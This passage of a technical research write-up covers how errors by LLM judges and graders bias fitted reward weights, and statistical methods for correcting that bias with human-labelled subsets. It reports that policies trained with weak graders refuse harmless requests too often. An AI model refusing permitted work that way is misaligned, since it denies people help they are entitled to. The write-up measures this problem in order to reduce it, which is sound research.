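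For a criterion such as "hostile tone", errors in recognizing emotion matter most. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and a related model missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in African American English as in general American English. The best-performing models also falsely detected anger more often in African American English. The direction of dialect-related errors varies between systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one safety filter for image generators blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than in standard English, while another was slightly less likely to catch toxic prompts in dialect.

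### Rule-Based Rewards by grader size

Mu and colleagues' 2024 experiments are still useful because they measured error by category in both the reward and the trained policy, though the graders they used are now outdated. The table shows how often the fitted reward ranked a flawed completion above the ideal one.

| Prompts that call for | Smallest grader | Second size | Third size | Largest grader |
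|---|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful answer | 32.67% | 17.33% | 5.43% | 1.52% |
| A soft refusal | 23.23% | 3.54% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| A hard refusal | 5.18% | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.28% |

Larger graders made fewer errors in every category, but their error rates still differed between categories. The second-smallest grader's error rate was 20 times as high for helpful answers as for hard refusals, and the largest grader's was still about five times as high. One likely reason is that a grader can recognize a hard refusal from stock phrases, but has to judge completeness and accuracy to recognize a good answer. The largest grader was least accurate on the proposition "fully complies", at 82.9%.

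The policies changed as these error rates would suggest. Safety stayed about constant as the grader grew, while needless refusals became less common. The style of hard refusals followed a U-shape. Policies trained with the smallest graders refused too often but in good style, and those trained with mid-sized graders refused less but in worse style. Only the largest grader produced good results on both.

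This pattern is consistent with a weak grader giving too little reward for answering harmless requests, but the experiment can't separate the effect of bad weights from that of bad scores during training. Each grader supplied the features for fitting the weights and also scored the policy's responses, so the weights and scores changed together. A crossed design could separate their effects by using the large grader to fit the weights and the small one to score responses, and vice versa. If needless refusals depended only on which grader scored the responses, correcting the weights would do little to reduce them.

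Differences between categories can also arise from causes unrelated to the judge. Even with the largest grader, the policy's soft refusals had poor style at first. The training set had only about a quarter as many prompts for soft refusals as for helpful answers. When Mu and colleagues raised the number of soft-refusal prompts to match, style improved without harming other safety behavior.

The fit also depended on matching each prompt to the right response type. Each type had its own features and weights, and an automatic process decided which type a prompt called for. It agreed with human labels on 85% of the prompts it assigned to helpful answers, 90% of those it assigned to hard refusals and 96% of those it assigned to soft refusals. At those rates, about 700 of the 5,871 training prompts, or 12%, received weights meant for a different response type.

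A sorting error can do more damage than a low J because it can reverse the reward instead of shrinking it. Suppose complying normally lowers the reward by 1.8 points but raises it by 1.8 points on prompts wrongly sorted as harmless. If 20% of the prompts get the wrong weights and the policy can't distinguish them, the average penalty for complying falls to 1.08 points, less than the 1.2 points of extra helpfulness. If the policy can distinguish them, for instance because they all resemble news reports, it can learn to comply on those prompts alone. The human labels may also contain mistakes, so the 12% figure measures disagreement and may overstate the error.

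### Separate weights, calibration and more labels

Fitting a separate weight for each category can widen the difference in behavior. Suppose two categories are equally common, half of the responses in each meet the criterion, and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity. People's true weight is 2 in both categories, and the developer fits ratings of single responses by least squares. The table shows the effective penalty under four choices.

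| Choice of weights | Weight where J = 0.9 | Weight where J = 0.5 | Effective penalty where J = 0.9 | Effective penalty where J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight in both | 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| One naive weight | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Separate naive weights | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| True weight divided by J | 2.2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With separate naive weights, the judge's errors reduce the penalty twice, once by shrinking the weight and again when the judge scores the policy. The effective penalty is therefore w × J², which is more than three times as large in the first category as in the second. Separate weights rely less on the judge where it is less informative, so they predict people's ratings better than one pooled weight but give the policy less incentive to behave well there.

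Calibrating the judge's scores within each category has the same effect. The calibrated scores would be 0.95 and 0.05 in the first category, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the second. The fit recovers the true weight of 2, but the average score gap between true and false cases is only 0.81 in the first category and 0.25 in the second, so the effective penalties are again 1.62 and 0.50.

Dividing the true weight by J makes the penalties equal, but it also increases the effect of each mistake. In the second category, the judge wrongly flags a quarter of clean responses, and each wrong flag subtracts 4 points.

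Calibration is more useful when the judge supplies the preferences. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human choices to adjust a judge's stated confidence so that it matches people's actual preference rate within many groups at once, a property called multicalibration. A group might be all pairs in which the first response is longer, or all pairs in which it comes from the judge's own model family. On five benchmarks, the adjustment reduced group-specific bias and improved predictions of human choices.

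The method can correct the judge's errors on groups that nobody named if an embedding, a numerical summary of the text, contains enough information about those errors. But *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that correction can fail for unnamed groups. For example, a judge that always reports 50% confidence is calibrated overall if people choose each response half the time, even if they always choose the first response in a group covering 10% of pairs. Naming the group removes this source of error, though the guarantee remains weaker for small groups.

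When the judge's confidence is adjusted by group before fitting weights, the groups should include those defined by each criterion's score difference. A logistic fit depends on the preference labels only through their average product with each of these differences. If the adjusted confidence matches people's preference rate at every value of each difference, fitting to it gives the same weights as fitting to human choices. The adjustment doesn't correct errors in the criterion scores, which shrink the weights just as they would with human preferences.

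Calibration and dividing by J both depend on human labels, and the categories where the judge is worst need the most labels. Suppose people check 100 true and 100 false cases in each category. The 95% confidence interval for J is about 0.84 to 0.96 in the first category, where J is 0.9, and 0.38 to 0.62 in the second, where J is 0.5. Dividing by J could then give the second category a weight anywhere from 3.2 to 5.3. Estimating J with the same relative precision in both categories would take about 13 times as many labels in the second.

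Labels also let a developer check whether the errors within a category are still related to people's preferences. In Farahat's data, the errors within groups were related to pay. Adjusting for each group's error rates alone would have left about two thirds of the bias.

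## Choosing and sizing the human-checked subset

Any correction for judge error needs human labels, which are expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reported that its trusted reference labels cost about 16 times as much as judge scores. Developers therefore have people check only part of the fitting data, called the validation subset, and which responses they choose matters as much as how many.

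### What each record has to contain

Building a confusion table requires only the true label and the judge's answer for each response. Correcting a weight also requires the recorded preference and the scores on the other criteria for the same responses. Without the preferences, a developer can't test for differential error. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend predicting the judge's answer from the true label and the other variables, then testing whether adding the outcome, here the preference, improves the prediction. In the simplest case, the developer compares the judge's false-alarm rates on clean responses that people chose and clean responses that people rejected. With 100 clean responses of each kind, this comparison would detect a rise from 10% to 25% about 80% of the time and would miss most smaller differences.

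The other criteria matter because when the judge misjudges one criterion, the fit shifts credit to whatever occurs with it. Methods that model the judge's errors, by likelihood or imputation, also need records that cover the criteria together.

The subset should also come from the fitting data, because error rates measured elsewhere may not apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for judges that graded two models' answers to the same exam questions. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. On math, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had nearly equal values of 0.67 and 0.64. In one comparison, applying a single set of error rates to both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

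### The Gold set

Mu and colleagues collected human labels for a different purpose, to improve the grader's prompt. Their Gold set has 518 synthetic completions: 268 for prompts that call for a helpful answer, 132 for those that call for a hard refusal and 118 for those that call for a soft refusal. Researchers labeled the propositions for each completion. They then ran the grader on the set, studied its mistakes, reworded its prompt and repeated these steps until accuracy was high.

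Tuning a grader on the Gold labels is a reasonable way to improve it, but those labels can't correct the fitted weights. The roughly 27,000 completions used for fitting have no human labels. Each Gold conversation has only one labeled completion, so we can't compare the grader's errors on better and worse responses to the same conversation. Mu and colleagues generated the Gold set to cover many kinds of behavior, so a proposition may not be as common there as in the fitting data. The accuracy figures are also probably a little high, because the tuning cycle they describe used all the Gold data, even though they list a split of 351 training and 167 test completions.

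The set is also effectively smaller than its total size, because each response type has its own weights. For six propositions used mainly for soft refusals, the largest grader's accuracies are all whole multiples of 1/116, so they were probably measured on about 116 completions. The reported standard errors, however, would be consistent with a sample of more than 500. At 95% accuracy, 116 completions give a standard error of 2 percentage points, about twice the reported figure.

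### Which responses to label

Suppose the fitting data contain 10,000 responses and 5% of them meet a criterion. The earlier 0.90/0.90 judge would flag 1,400 of them (14%). A simple random sample of 200 responses needs no special analysis but would contain only about 10 true cases.

Stratified sampling divides the responses into groups and draws from each. Drawing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses would yield about 33 true cases, but the raw counts would give a prevalence of 16% instead of 5% and a specificity of 0.59 instead of 0.90. To correct this, the developer weights each label by the number of responses it represents, here 14 for a flagged response and 86 for an unflagged one. The developer therefore has to know every response's chance of selection.

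Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, compared such designs on the records of 2,012 HIV patients, all of which auditors had checked. They divided the patients into four groups by their unchecked outcome and predictor values. The smallest group had 42 patients. Random samples of 200 contained about four of those 42 on average, and the model was unstable or failed to converge in 118 of 1,000 repeats. A two-wave design first sampled the groups equally, then used the results to decide where the second half of the labels would help most. The variance of its estimates was 86% smaller than under random sampling but only 14% smaller than under equal sampling throughout, so equal sampling accounted for most of the reduction.

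For preference data, the corresponding groups are pairs in which the judge flags only the winner, only the loser, both or neither. With twenty criteria, the best sample for estimating one weight may be poor for estimating another. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* addresses this problem for health records. People can at least label every criterion each time they read a response.

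Another option is to sample where the judge is unsure. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) trains a model to predict a language model's errors from its stated confidence and uses the predictions to set each text's chance of selection. The analysis accounts for those chances, so its estimates are unbiased in large samples no matter how biased the language model is. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to demographic groups whose opinions a model predicts badly, and keeps every group's chance above zero. Labeling only the 200 least confident answers would give the judge's confident mistakes no chance of selection, and no weighting could correct for their absence.

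The evidence that uncertainty sampling helps is mixed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested random, low-confidence and learned sampling on 37 annotation tasks, and found that the choice made little difference compared with how researchers then used the labels. But there the language model's labels were the outcome in a two-group comparison. Rare criteria that enter a fit as inputs probably benefit more from careful sampling, as the HIV records did. *Metric Match* (2026) uses synthetic labels to choose texts for measuring how closely a judge's scores track people's, and a sample chosen for that purpose may not be good for correcting a weight.

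When the fit uses pairs, people should label both responses in each pair they check. In the earlier example, with a 0.90/0.90 judge, a prevalence of 50% and a within-pair correlation of 0.8, λ is 0.33. If people label both responses in 100 pairs on which the judge's answers differ, the standard error of λ is 0.05. If they label only one response in each of 200 such pairs, it is 0.07, and they would need about twice as many labels to bring it down to 0.05. They also couldn't tell how often the judge makes the same mistake on both responses, which affects λ.

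### How many labels

The judge in the earlier example flags 14% of responses. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, J is 0.80, the implied prevalence is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5%, and the attenuation factor is 0.32. If a least-squares fit to ratings of single responses gives a naive weight of 0.63, the corrected weight is 0.63/0.32, or 2.0. The table shows how the corrected weight changes with the specificity. The flag rate is fixed at 14% because the developer can count the flags.

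| Specificity | Implied prevalence | Attenuation factor | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 9.5% | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 0.92 | 7.3% | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 5.0% | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 0.88 | 2.6% | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 0.86 | 0% | 0 | undefined |

With 100 true negatives, the standard error of a specificity of 0.90 is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03. Moving the specificity by one standard error in either direction gives corrected weights of 1.2 and 7.7. In about 12% of samples of this size, people would find 14 or more false alarms, which implies that no response meets the criterion. By this calculation, reducing the standard error to about 20% of the weight would take roughly 1,300 true negatives, and reducing it to 10% would take about 5,100.

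Sensitivity hardly matters here. If it were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the corrected weight would be 2.03, and if it were 1.00, 1.98. The attenuation factor can be written as

λ = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) × (1 − prevalence) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))

The first bracket, 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04, is approximately the share of responses that are correctly flagged true cases. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate therefore changes it by a quarter. Sensitivity has little effect here because it affects only the prevalence, and when a criterion is rare, 1 − prevalence stays close to 1. This helps because sensitivity is estimated from true cases, and finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about 2,000 labels. Sensitivity does matter once the judge scores the policy, since it changes J.

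When the subset comes from the fitting data, λ can be estimated with far fewer human labels. λ is the share of true cases among the judge's yeses minus the share among its noes, here 0.32 − 0.006. With 100 labels from each group, the standard error is 15% of λ, and the 95% interval for the corrected weight runs from about 1.5 to 2.8. A random sample of 200 would include only 28 flagged responses and give a standard error of 28%. Both figures assume that the fitting data are large enough for the naive weight to have little sampling error. This method fails if the subset comes from other data with a different prevalence.

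### Why correcting an average doesn't correct a weight

Much of the recent work on judge error concerns averages, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It takes the earlier formula for the share of responses that a judge marks yes, here the flag rate, and solves it for the prevalence:

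corrected prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to language-model judges and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Their example of an interval shorter than 0.1 from about 200 human labels has a raw score of 30%, exactly what false positives alone would produce, so the estimate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. At a raw score of 50%, 200 labels split equally between correct and incorrect answers give an interval about 0.21 wide.

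The correction is robust to changes in prevalence. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of correct answers in the human-checked set, the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the bias of the paper's own calibration method reached 0.14 in either direction. But dividing by J magnifies errors in the estimated rates, which makes the corrected score noisier. If prevalence is the same in both sets, the alternatives in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) make better use of the labels. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity equals specificity, the corrected score can have a lower variance than the human labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, had error rates low enough to beat the human labels.

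The Rogan–Gladen correction is the wrong tool for correcting a weight. Suppose a developer applies the formula to each answer in the 14% example. A yes becomes (1 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1.125, a no becomes −0.125, and the average becomes the correct 5%. But the regression still compares the same flagged responses with the same unflagged ones. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't affect the slope, and dividing the scores by 0.80 multiplies the slope by 0.80. The refitted weight is 0.50, which is further from the true weight of 2.0 than the naive 0.63.

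Misses and false alarms cancel in an average, so a judge that makes equal numbers of each gets the average exactly right with no correction. The fitted weights still shrink, because they depend on which responses the errors fall on and how people rated those responses, not just on how many errors there are in each direction.

### When the human labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the human labels are correct. Suppose labelers catch 95% of true cases and wrongly say yes to 2% of clean responses, and their errors are independent of the judge's. At a prevalence of 5%, two such labelers would agree on 96% of responses, but 29% of their yes labels would be wrong. The judge's sensitivity measured against those labels would be 0.67 instead of 0.90.

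The effect of human labeling errors on the weight depends on how the developer uses the labels. Independent human errors multiply the measured λ by the labelers' discrimination, here 0.95 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.93. Dividing the naive weight by this smaller λ gives 2.15, which is too high. Fitting the ratings directly to the human labels gives 1.4, because human errors shrink a weight just as a judge's errors do. A large gap between the two results therefore suggests a problem with the labels.

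Mistakes that labelers share with the judge have the opposite effect on the correction. If the labelers' false alarms all fall on responses that the judge also flags, the judge looks better than it is, and the corrected weight is only 1.45. Labelers are likely to share the judge's mistakes if they can see its answers, so developers should hide those answers from them.

Having several people label each response helps when their mistakes are independent. A majority of three labelers with the error rates above would wrongly say yes to 0.1% of clean responses, and the corrected weight would be 2.02. Taking a majority doesn't remove mistakes the labelers share, such as those caused by vague instructions. Rechecking only the responses on which the first labeler and the judge disagree takes less work, but it misses any mistake that both made.

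Some disagreement comes from people's differing views of what counts as judgmental, not from error. Lee and colleagues suggest that the target may then have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single answer. A developer who wants a yes/no label has to choose whose majority counts. Dropping the disputed responses, as *Large Language Model Hacking* did to get clean labels, would leave the easy cases and probably overstate J. High agreement between people doesn't make a judge safe to use either, since the same study found no significant correlation between human agreement and the risk of wrong conclusions from a language model's labels.

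The judge's probabilities can help locate disputed responses. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used news sentences that five people had each classified as factual, opinion or mixed. When a language model labelled a sentence factual or opinion, more people tended to agree with the label if the model had given it a higher probability. There was no such trend for sentences the model labelled mixed. Developers could use these probabilities to decide where to collect extra labels, as long as they record each response's chance of being selected.

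Labeling the same response more than once leaves fewer labels for new responses. In the example with 2% human false alarms, labeling 200 responses once each, half of them flagged, gives a standard error of about 17%, much larger than the 7.5% bias from human mistakes. Labeling 67 responses three times each nearly removes the bias but raises the standard error to 26%. When both kinds of error are counted, labeling every response three times is better only above roughly 1,500 labels. Below that, it is better to label most responses once and a random subset more than once, which is enough to show how often the labelers disagree.

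## Correcting weights with a model of the judge's errors

The simplest way to use a validation subset is to fit the weights on it alone and ignore the judge. If the subset is a random sample, those weights are right on average, but with only a few hundred labels they are very noisy. The four methods below also use the unchecked data, by modeling how the judge's answers relate to the true labels. They are worth using only if they make the weights more precise without bringing back the bias from the judge's errors.

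Regression calibration, multiple imputation, SIMEX and maximum likelihood all predate language models. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), the design for a study comparing corrections for measurement error, chose the first three because they are accepted, well researched and easy to program. It also chose Bayesian estimation, which is closely related to maximum likelihood.

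### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each of the judge's answers with the expected true label. The developer first uses the checked responses to regress the true label on the judge's answer and the other criteria. The developer then uses this regression to predict the true label for every response, and fits the weights using these predictions.

In the earlier example with a prevalence of 5%, a yes becomes 0.32 and a no becomes 0.006. The gap between the two inputs shrinks from 1 to 0.32, so the fitted weight rises from 0.63 to the true 2.0.

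The calibration has to take the other criteria into account. In the apology example, a verdict of "declines" becomes 0.97 if the response apologizes and 0.79 if it doesn't. A verdict of "doesn't decline" becomes 0.21 if the response apologizes and 0.03 if it doesn't. Declining then gets its full weight of 2, and the apology's weight falls from 0.36 to zero. Calibrating on the judge's verdict alone would leave the apology's weight at 0.36.

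Fong and Tyler adapted the method to machine-learning classifiers. They split the human labels, using one part to train the classifier and the other to calibrate it, because a classifier looks more accurate on its own training data. In their study of 1.2 million Reddit comments, regressing true incivility on the classifier's prediction gave a slope of 0.38 in the training part and 0.24 in the calibration part. Using the training slope would have made the corrected coefficient more than a third too small.

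Fong and Tyler then combine the calibrated estimate with the estimate from human labels alone, weighting the two to minimize the variance. In simulations with 2,000 labels, a 72% accurate classifier and a true coefficient of 1, the naive estimate was about half the true value, while the combined estimate was right on average. When outcomes were noisy, the combined estimate's typical error was 0.36 with 10,000 unlabeled observations and 0.08 with a million, compared with 0.46 for human labels alone. When outcomes had little noise, the unlabeled data hardly helped. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that once unlabeled observations outnumber labeled ones ten to one, the method helps about as much as doubling the number of labels.

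Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, warn that confidence intervals from this kind of calibration can be too narrow when the unchecked data far outnumber the checked data. But in Fong and Tyler's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 97% of the time, even with a million unlabeled observations.

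In a Bradley-Terry fit, regression calibration is only approximate. It works well for mild preferences but poorly for strong ones, because it averages the labels before applying the curve that turns scores into choices. For the earlier pairs, with a 0.90/0.90 judge, a prevalence of 50% and a within-pair correlation of 0.8, the expected true difference is 0.33 when the judge marks only one response. Dividing the naive weight of −0.42 by 0.33 gives −1.29, compared with a true weight of −1.5. When the true weight is −4, the method gives only −2.0.

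Differential error is a more serious problem. In an earlier example, extra false alarms on informal responses, which people rated lower, gave judgmental language a weight of −0.15 instead of zero. If the fit omits informality, regression calibration moves the weight further from zero, to −0.24. The method is based on the assumption that the whole association between the judge's answers and the ratings comes from the true label. Correcting for the judge's errors therefore scales up the whole association, including the part that those errors created.

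Adding the preference to the calibration regression doesn't solve this, because the input would then contain the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the paired example, where the error is nondifferential and the true weight is −1.5, including the preference gives a weight of about −5.9.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood treats the true label as unknown and accounts for every value it could have. TeBlunthuis and colleagues' version, maximum likelihood adjustment, combines a model of the outcome, a model of the judge's errors and a model of how often the criterion is met.

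Adapted to a Bradley-Terry fit with one misjudged criterion, it works as follows. Let y be 1 if people preferred response 1 and 0 if they preferred response 2. Let A₁ and A₂ be the judge's answers on the two responses, t₁ and t₂ their possible true labels, and z the differences on the other criteria, which have weights v. For a pair that nobody has checked, the likelihood is

L = Σ P(y | t₁ − t₂, z) × P(A₁, A₂ | t₁, t₂, z, y) × P(t₁, t₂ | z)

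where the sum covers the four combinations of t₁ and t₂, and

P(y = 1 | t₁ − t₂, z) = σ(w(t₁ − t₂) + v·z)

For a checked pair, only the term with the known labels remains. The fit finds the parameters of the three models that maximize the product of the likelihoods of all pairs.

The table shows the calculation for one pair from the example above. The judge marks only response 1 as judgmental, people prefer response 2, and the responses are otherwise equal.

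| True labels (response 1, response 2) | Prevalence model | Error model | Preference model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.0331 |
| no, yes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| yes, yes | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0203 |
| no, no | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0203 |

The products add up to 0.074, and the first row supplies 45% of that. So if the marked response lost, there is a 45% chance that the judge found a real difference. If it won, the same calculation gives 15%. When all three models are right, the fit recovers the true weight of −1.5 in large samples, because the sum keeps the possible labels separate instead of averaging them.

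Using the unchecked pairs as well as the checked ones improves precision by a limited amount. Suppose people check 100 pairs on which the judge's answers differ, out of 10,000 pairs in total. Fitting only the checked pairs gives a standard error of about 0.45, while maximum likelihood with nondifferential error gives about 0.28. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 2.5 times as many checked pairs. Even with unlimited unchecked pairs, the standard error would be about 0.25, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

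Maximum likelihood can handle differential error because the error model includes the preference y. In the example with informal responses, the checked data would show that false alarms are more common on low-rated responses. The fit would then treat a yes on an unchecked low-rated response as more likely to be a false alarm, which removes the spurious weight if the error model is correct.

Putting y in the error model accounts for the dependence between the judge's answer and the preference without changing the preference model. Adding the judge's answer to the preference model instead would change w. Because the answer is correlated with the true label, it would absorb part of the label's effect, and w would no longer be the weight that true labels give.

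The main practical obstacle is the number of criteria. Each misjudged criterion has an unknown label on each response, so K of them give 4ᴷ hidden states per pair. That is 1,024 for five criteria and more than a billion for the 15 propositions that Mu and colleagues used for hard refusals. If the judge also supplied the preferences, the number doubles. The sum over these states doesn't split into a separate sum for each criterion, because the preference depends on all of them together.

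A developer can sample the hidden labels instead of summing over every combination of them. Battaglia and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the likelihood, to fit models with many unknown quantities. The likelihood has no gradient with respect to yes/no labels, so they need a different sampler, such as one that redraws each label in turn. Sampling reduces the computation, but the developer still has to specify how the judge's errors on different criteria are related.

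### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation treats the true labels of unchecked pairs as missing data. The developer uses the checked pairs to model the true labels from the judge's answers, the other criteria and the preference. The developer then draws random labels for the unchecked pairs from this model and fits the weights as if those labels were real. The developer repeats the draws and the fit many times and averages the weights. The standard errors of the averaged weights combine the usual sampling error with the variation between repeats.

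The imputation model should include the preference even when the judge's error is nondifferential. In the paired example, the draws should produce a real difference 45% of the time when the marked response lost and 15% of the time when it won. A model that ignores the preference would use 33% in both cases. The imputed labels would then contain too little information about the choices, and the fitted weight would be −0.34, further from −1.5 than the naive estimate of −0.42. Regression calibration can't use the preference this way because it plugs in an average, whereas imputation draws a label at random.

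Imputation works better than maximum likelihood when many variables are misjudged. In *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, Shaw and Shepherd (2026) analyzed synthetic data modeled on the health records of 10,335 mothers and their children, with checked versions of 996. Each analysis required imputing 7 to 16 variables. For most of these they used `mice`, an R package that models one variable at a time given the others, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables.

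They also tried a form of maximum likelihood that makes few assumptions about the errors. Its error model can include only two or three variables, so they compressed the data into two factors that captured about 30% of the variance. Fitting a single model still took hours. The estimates differed most from those of the other methods for depression, public insurance and tobacco use, which were among the variables with the most errors.

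Imputation depends on a correct model of the true labels, and when the validation subset is small, most of the labels come from that model. The usual standard errors can also be wrong if the imputation model and the preference model contradict each other, for example because one includes an interaction that the other leaves out. Shaw and Shepherd recommend resampling the data in such cases. Very accurate measurements also cause a problem, because `mice` by default drops a predictor that nearly duplicates the variable it predicts. Recorded sex nearly duplicated true sex in their data, with 3 errors in 996 records.

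Fong and Tyler are more skeptical of imputation and maximum likelihood. They argue that when people have labeled only a tiny share of the data, small mistakes in the patterns learned from that share cause large errors in the estimates. On the Reddit data, multiple imputation gave a 95% interval from −3.77 to 1.83, wider than the interval from human labels alone.

### MC-SIMEX

MC-SIMEX, short for misclassification simulation and extrapolation, adds errors to the judge's answers on purpose to find out how the weight responds. It needs the judge's error rates but no human label for any particular response in the fitting data. Brøndum, Michaelsen and Bøgsted (2020), in *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering*, describe the steps:

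1. Flip some of the judge's answers at random, using its own error rates. Do this at several levels of added error, with many simulated datasets at each level.
2. Fit the weights to every dataset and average them at each level.
3. Draw a curve through the averages, including the original weight.
4. Extend the curve back to the point where the judge would make no errors.

Suppose the true weight is 2, half of the responses meet the criterion, and the developer fits ratings of single responses by least squares. The 0.90/0.90 judge gives a weight of 1.60. Flipping 10% of its answers lowers this to 1.28, and flipping 10% again lowers it to 1.02. A quadratic curve through these three values reaches 1.98 at zero error, close to the true weight.

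If the same judge labels pairs of responses whose true labels have a correlation of 0.8, and the model is fitted to the differences within pairs, the three weights are 0.66, 0.38 and 0.26. The quadratic extrapolates to only 1.08. For single responses with a criterion that occurs in 5% of them, it extrapolates to 1.05. In both cases the true curve rises steeply as the error rate approaches zero, but the simulated datasets all lie on its flatter part. MC-SIMEX therefore does worst on rare criteria and similar responses, where the naive weight needs the most correction.

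Brøndum and colleagues tested the method in logistic regressions with a true coefficient of 2. With 1,000 observations in two equal groups, the naive estimate was too low by 0.69, the MC-SIMEX estimate by 0.12 and the regression calibration estimate by 0.03. They also tried unequal groups with a clustering algorithm that tends to produce groups of equal size, which made the assumed error rates wrong. The MC-SIMEX estimate was then too low by 0.72, compared with 1.15 for the naive estimate, and the 95% intervals from MC-SIMEX contained the true value only 9% of the time.

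The standard version flips answers without regard to the preference, so it can't correct differential error. It also requires knowing how errors on different criteria are related, because flipping each criterion separately would miss a halo effect. Shaw and Shepherd know of no ready-made version for data like theirs, which have up to 18 error-prone variables and an error-prone outcome.

The method needs no likelihood, so it could be applied to a hinge loss like Mu and colleagues'. Their fit is quick enough to repeat a few hundred times, but a developer would first have to convert the grader's probabilities to yes/no answers or use a version of the method for continuous scores.

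### Four simulations

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated data with known coefficients. Each dataset had 1,000 to 10,000 observations with a classifier's labels and 100 to 400 with human labels. The regressions had two explanatory variables with a correlation of 0.24. In two of the four simulations, the classifier measured one of these variables, like a judge scoring a criterion. In the other two, it measured the outcome, like a judge choosing the preferred response.

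They tested Fong and Tyler's version of regression calibration, multiple imputation with 200 imputed datasets, their own maximum likelihood adjustment, and Zhang's pseudo-likelihood method, which plugs in rates from a confusion table instead of estimating an error model. They left out MC-SIMEX because they considered it needlessly complicated when human labels are available. In the table, "recovered" means the estimates centered on the true coefficient of the explanatory variable of interest.

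| What the classifier measured | Accuracy | Naive | Regression calibration | Multiple imputation | Pseudo-likelihood | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variable, nondifferential error | 72% | Too small | Recovered | Recovered | Biased | Recovered |
| Explanatory variable, differential error | 74% | Wrong sign | Biased | Recovered | Biased | Recovered |
| Outcome, random error | 72% | Biased | Not tested | Biased | Biased | Recovered |
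| Outcome, error related to an explanatory variable | 73% | Biased | Not tested | Biased | Biased | Recovered |

When the judge's errors were nondifferential, regression calibration and maximum likelihood gained more precision from additional unchecked data than multiple imputation did. Pseudo-likelihood stayed biased when human labels covered only a small part of the data, probably because it does not model prevalence.

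In the differential case, the classifier gave fewer positive labels when the outcome was higher than the explanatory variables predicted. A judge would behave this way if it often missed a desirable property in responses that people liked for other reasons. The correlation between the classifier's labels and the unexplained part of the outcome was only −0.17, but this reversed the sign of the naive coefficient. The two methods that use the outcome to infer the true label recovered the true coefficient. With few human labels, regression calibration was nearly as bad as the naive estimate, but it improved as the labeled share grew because it also relies on the human-only estimate.

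When the classifier measured the outcome, only maximum likelihood recovered the true values. If the classifier's errors were related to an explanatory variable, as with a judge that favors long responses, maximum likelihood needed a large dataset to do much better than human labels alone. When the errors were random and there were few human labels, its confidence intervals were inaccurate.

Multiple imputation may have failed on outcomes because of the software. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the Amelia package, which assumes that all variables jointly follow a normal distribution. Yes/no labels violate this assumption. Shaw and Shepherd avoided it by imputing yes/no variables with logistic regression. The failure is therefore weak evidence against imputation in general.

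TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend trying a fit on human labels alone first, because it recovered the true values in all four simulations, though less precisely.

The simulations differ from a reward fit in some ways. When the classifier measured an explanatory variable, the outcome was a continuous score, like a rating, and no simulation used pairs of similar responses. The classifier also measured only one variable at a time, while a judge may score twenty criteria.

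### When the error model is wrong

TeBlunthuis and colleagues repeated both cases of systematic error with an error model that left out a relevant variable. When the classifier measured an explanatory variable, maximum likelihood still came close to that variable's coefficient, but its estimate for the other variable, which was measured accurately, was clearly biased. The estimate for that same variable was also biased when the classifier measured the outcome. A developer who checks only the weight of the misjudged criterion could therefore miss bias in the other weights.

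The outcome model matters too. When they made the distribution of a continuous outcome increasingly non-normal, maximum likelihood became biased under differential error, although regression calibration could be worse. Under nondifferential error, both methods remained effective, and regression calibration was more robust. When the outcome is a choice between responses, the corresponding risk is that preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve.

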